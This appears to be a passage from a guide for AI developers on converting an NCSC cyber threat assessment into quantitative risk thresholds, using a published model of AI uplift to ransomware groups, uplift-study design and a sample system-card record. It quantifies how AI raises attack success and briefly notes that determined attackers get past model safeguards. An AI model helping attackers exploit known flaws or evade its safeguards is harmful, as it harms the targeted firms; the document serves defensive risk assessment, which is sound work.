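Jackson and colleagues recommend breaking a threshold into variables and giving each a range of probabilities. They also suggest linking the variables in a Bayesian network, a model in which new evidence about one variable updates the estimates for the others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

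One of the nine fits the NCSC's judgement closely. Criminal groups of about ten people, each with around $1 million, break into firms with 75 to 250 employees through known flaws. They steal data, encrypt the firm's files and demand a ransom. The calculation has four factors:

*expected damage per year = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success*

Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, 10 groups would each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt would have a 6.4% chance of success, and each success would cause about $0.8 million in damage. That comes to 2,000 attempts, 128 successes and $102 million in damage a year.

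The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, all of which must succeed. The groups have a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of then running their software and a 70% chance of gaining wider access, so 21% of attempts get through these three steps. The other six are generally easier, at 65% to 90% each, but the chance of completing all six is only about 30%.

To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two public hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Most of the estimates came from copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulating experts in five professional roles. The table multiplies the most likely value of each factor, after rounding.

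| | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8m | $0.9m | $0.95m |
| Expected damage per year | $102m | $255m | about $600m |

On these figures, the AI of October 2025 multiplies the damage by 2.5 and adds $153 million a year.

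The uncertainty is much larger than that difference. Murray and colleagues ran a simulation that drew each factor from its range 100,000 times. With the AI of October 2025, 90% of the results fell between about $9 million and $1.7 billion a year, and the most common result was about $103 million. That figure is the peak of a simulated distribution, so it isn't comparable with the $102 million baseline, which is a simple product of most likely values, and their closeness doesn't show that AI adds nothing.

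Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values in this way is statistically unsound, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. A developer should treat the $255 million as an illustration of the method and replace the inputs with its own.

### Which assumption drives the answer

Most of the increase from $102 million to $255 million comes from a higher chance of success, which multiplies the damage by 1.7. The other three factors together multiply it by about 1.45.

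The total depends more on the number of groups. The next table starts from the $255 million estimate and varies one assumption at a time across the range the simulated experts gave.

| Assumption | Range | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 4 to 58 | $85m to $1.2bn |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 to 588 | $84m to $700m |
| Chance of running the attackers' software | 10% to 92% | $42m to $385m |
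| Damage per success | $0.34m to $2.2m | $96m to $620m |

The number of groups is also among the weakest inputs. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by someone else. They then estimated what share worked in groups of about ten, attacked firms of this size, both stole and encrypted data, and got in through known flaws. Multiplying these shares left about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40, before accounting for any effect from AI. Doubling any one of these shares would double the expected damage.

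Changing one assumption at a time can exaggerate its importance, though. When all the factors varied together in the full simulation, none dominated the uncertainty.

The choice of experts can affect the result as much as anything in the table. Nine human specialists who also made estimates for this scenario expected far more help from AI than the simulated experts did. The resulting increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human estimates also varied widely, so they aren't necessarily more accurate, but a developer that used only the simulated experts would be choosing the lower estimate of risk.

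### From an amount of damage to a test result

The developer now has to decide how much added damage is too much. Jackson and colleagues call this a societal question, which better statistics can't settle. A threshold of $1 billion in a single incident, like the one in OpenAI's governance framework, wouldn't help, because it doesn't count the combined damage from separate $0.8 million attacks.

Suppose the developer decides that its model must not double the expected damage, which means adding no more than about $100 million a year. There is a precedent for using a doubling as the threshold in OpenAI's 2023 draft framework, where OpenAI proposed that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks. Jackson and colleagues note that OpenAI later removed this measure for unknown reasons.

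A developer can use a relative limit without knowing how many groups there were to begin with. But under a relative limit, doubling a rare harm counts the same as doubling a common one, so the developer should also publish the dollar estimate.

The developer can test the limit with an uplift study in which teams of moderately skilled testers attack isolated copies of a small firm's network. Half the teams use the model with its safeguards turned off, and the others use no AI. The developer counts successful attacks per working week, because the NCSC's judgement is about the volume of attacks. Murray and colleagues estimate that each attempt takes about five person-days of work, so a model that halved this could let a group attack twice as many firms, even if each attack were no more likely to succeed.

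The study can't measure whether AI attracts new groups or makes each attack more damaging. In the estimates for October 2025, these two effects together multiply the damage by 1.35. Total damage therefore stays below double only if the improvement per team is less than 2 ÷ 1.35, or about 1.5 times. The model counts as reaching the threshold if teams using it achieve at least 1.5 times as many successes per week, or if the study is too small to rule that out.

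Ruling it out takes many attempts. Suppose the developer tests only the first three steps, both sets of teams work at the same speed, and both succeed 21% of the time. With 100 independent attempts on each side, the 95% confidence interval would still extend up to about 1.7 times. The developer would need about 180 attempts on each side to bring the upper limit below 1.5 times, or about 680 if it tested the complete attack. Testing only the first three steps takes fewer attempts, but it assumes that the model doesn't help with the other six.

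According to the published estimates, the best AI of October 2025 had already passed this threshold, because it improved each group's results by a factor of about 1.85. Newer models are much more capable, and the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* describes their progress as changing the risk for every organisation. A developer releasing a leading model now should expect it to reach the threshold and should have safeguards ready.

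Safeguards would be another factor in the calculation. If they kept half the groups from using the model, the added damage would fall from $153 million to about $77 million. Murray and colleagues left this factor out because determined attackers could still get past most safeguards. A developer that includes it should base the figure on its own red-teaming.

The finished threat model looks like this:

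| Part | From the NCSC's text | Supplied by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Attackers in general, most of them using commercial or open-source AI | A criminal group of about ten people with around $1 million |
| Route | Known flaws in systems without the latest fixes | Nine steps, ending in data theft, encryption and a ransom demand |
| Present bottleneck | The short time before owners install a fix; the need for skilled people in advanced attacks | Five person-days per attempt; 79% of attempts fail in the first three steps |
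| What the model adds | Greater ability to exploit known flaws, and so more attacks | Estimated changes in all four factors |
| Size of harm | Nothing | $0.8 million per success; a limit of about $100 million in added damage a year |
| Test result that reaches the threshold | Nothing | 1.5 times as many successes per week, or a study that can't rule this out |

The NCSC gave only the direction of change, so the developer supplied every amount. That is reasonable, provided the developer doesn't present its own numbers as the government's.

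### A record to publish with the assessment

A short record lets outsiders see that division without reconstructing the whole calculation. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* set a useful example for the entry on departures, because they ask intelligence analysts to state how a judgement differs from those in earlier published assessments. A developer could publish something like this in its system card:

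| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Document and version | NCSC assessment of AI's impact on the cyber threat to 2027, published 7 May 2025 |
| Standing | Assessment by the UK government's cyber agency, written to inform policy and based partly on classified intelligence. It places no duty on developers. |
| Date the evidence stops | Not stated; 7 May 2025 at the latest. The estimates of AI's effect date from October 2025. |
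| Parts adopted | The judgement that AI will almost certainly increase attacks on systems without security fixes |
| Departures and reasons | We do not rely on the judgement that fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely, because AI agents breached a real company in 2026. We added all the numbers, because the NCSC gives none. |
| Date of next review | 5 April 2027, or sooner if the NCSC changes the judgement we adopted |

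The review date follows the four-month interval suggested earlier for claims about what models can do. The developer should explain under "departures" why it is keeping any 2025 judgement that the newer NCSC assessment has changed.

### Common failures

Most failures show up when a reviewer puts the government document, the threshold and the test plan side by side.

- The citation has no effect on the tests. The reviewer can ask which test the developer would drop if it deleted the citation. In the cyber example, the answer should be the study of attacks through known flaws. If the answer is "none", the document is only background.
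- The threshold is looser than the source implies. A developer might cite the NCSC on unpatched systems and then add safeguards only when its model can break into a fully patched network. The mismatch is visible when the threshold requires a stronger attacker, a harder target or a newer kind of attack than the passage it cites.
- The developer chose the source because it was mild. Quoting only the NCSC's view that fully automated attacks were "unlikely" would make the danger look remote, although the same document contains several "almost certain" warnings. A reviewer should read the judgements on either side of the quoted one, then look for anything newer from the same agency.
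- The threshold has no clear point of comparison. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in AI-written phishing emails, against 12% for ordinary ones. Human experts did about as well as the AI. The same result therefore shows a more than fourfold improvement or almost none, depending on whom the developer compares the model with.
- The threshold depends on words such as "meaningful" or "significant", with no number behind them. A strict cut-off has a weakness too, since a model that scores 1.45 is hardly safer than one that scores 1.55, so the developer should publish the result and its confidence interval as well as the verdict.
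- The developer drops a condition. The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable only if defences lagged or stayed the same. A system card that gives the 40–50% range without that condition misreports the judgement.
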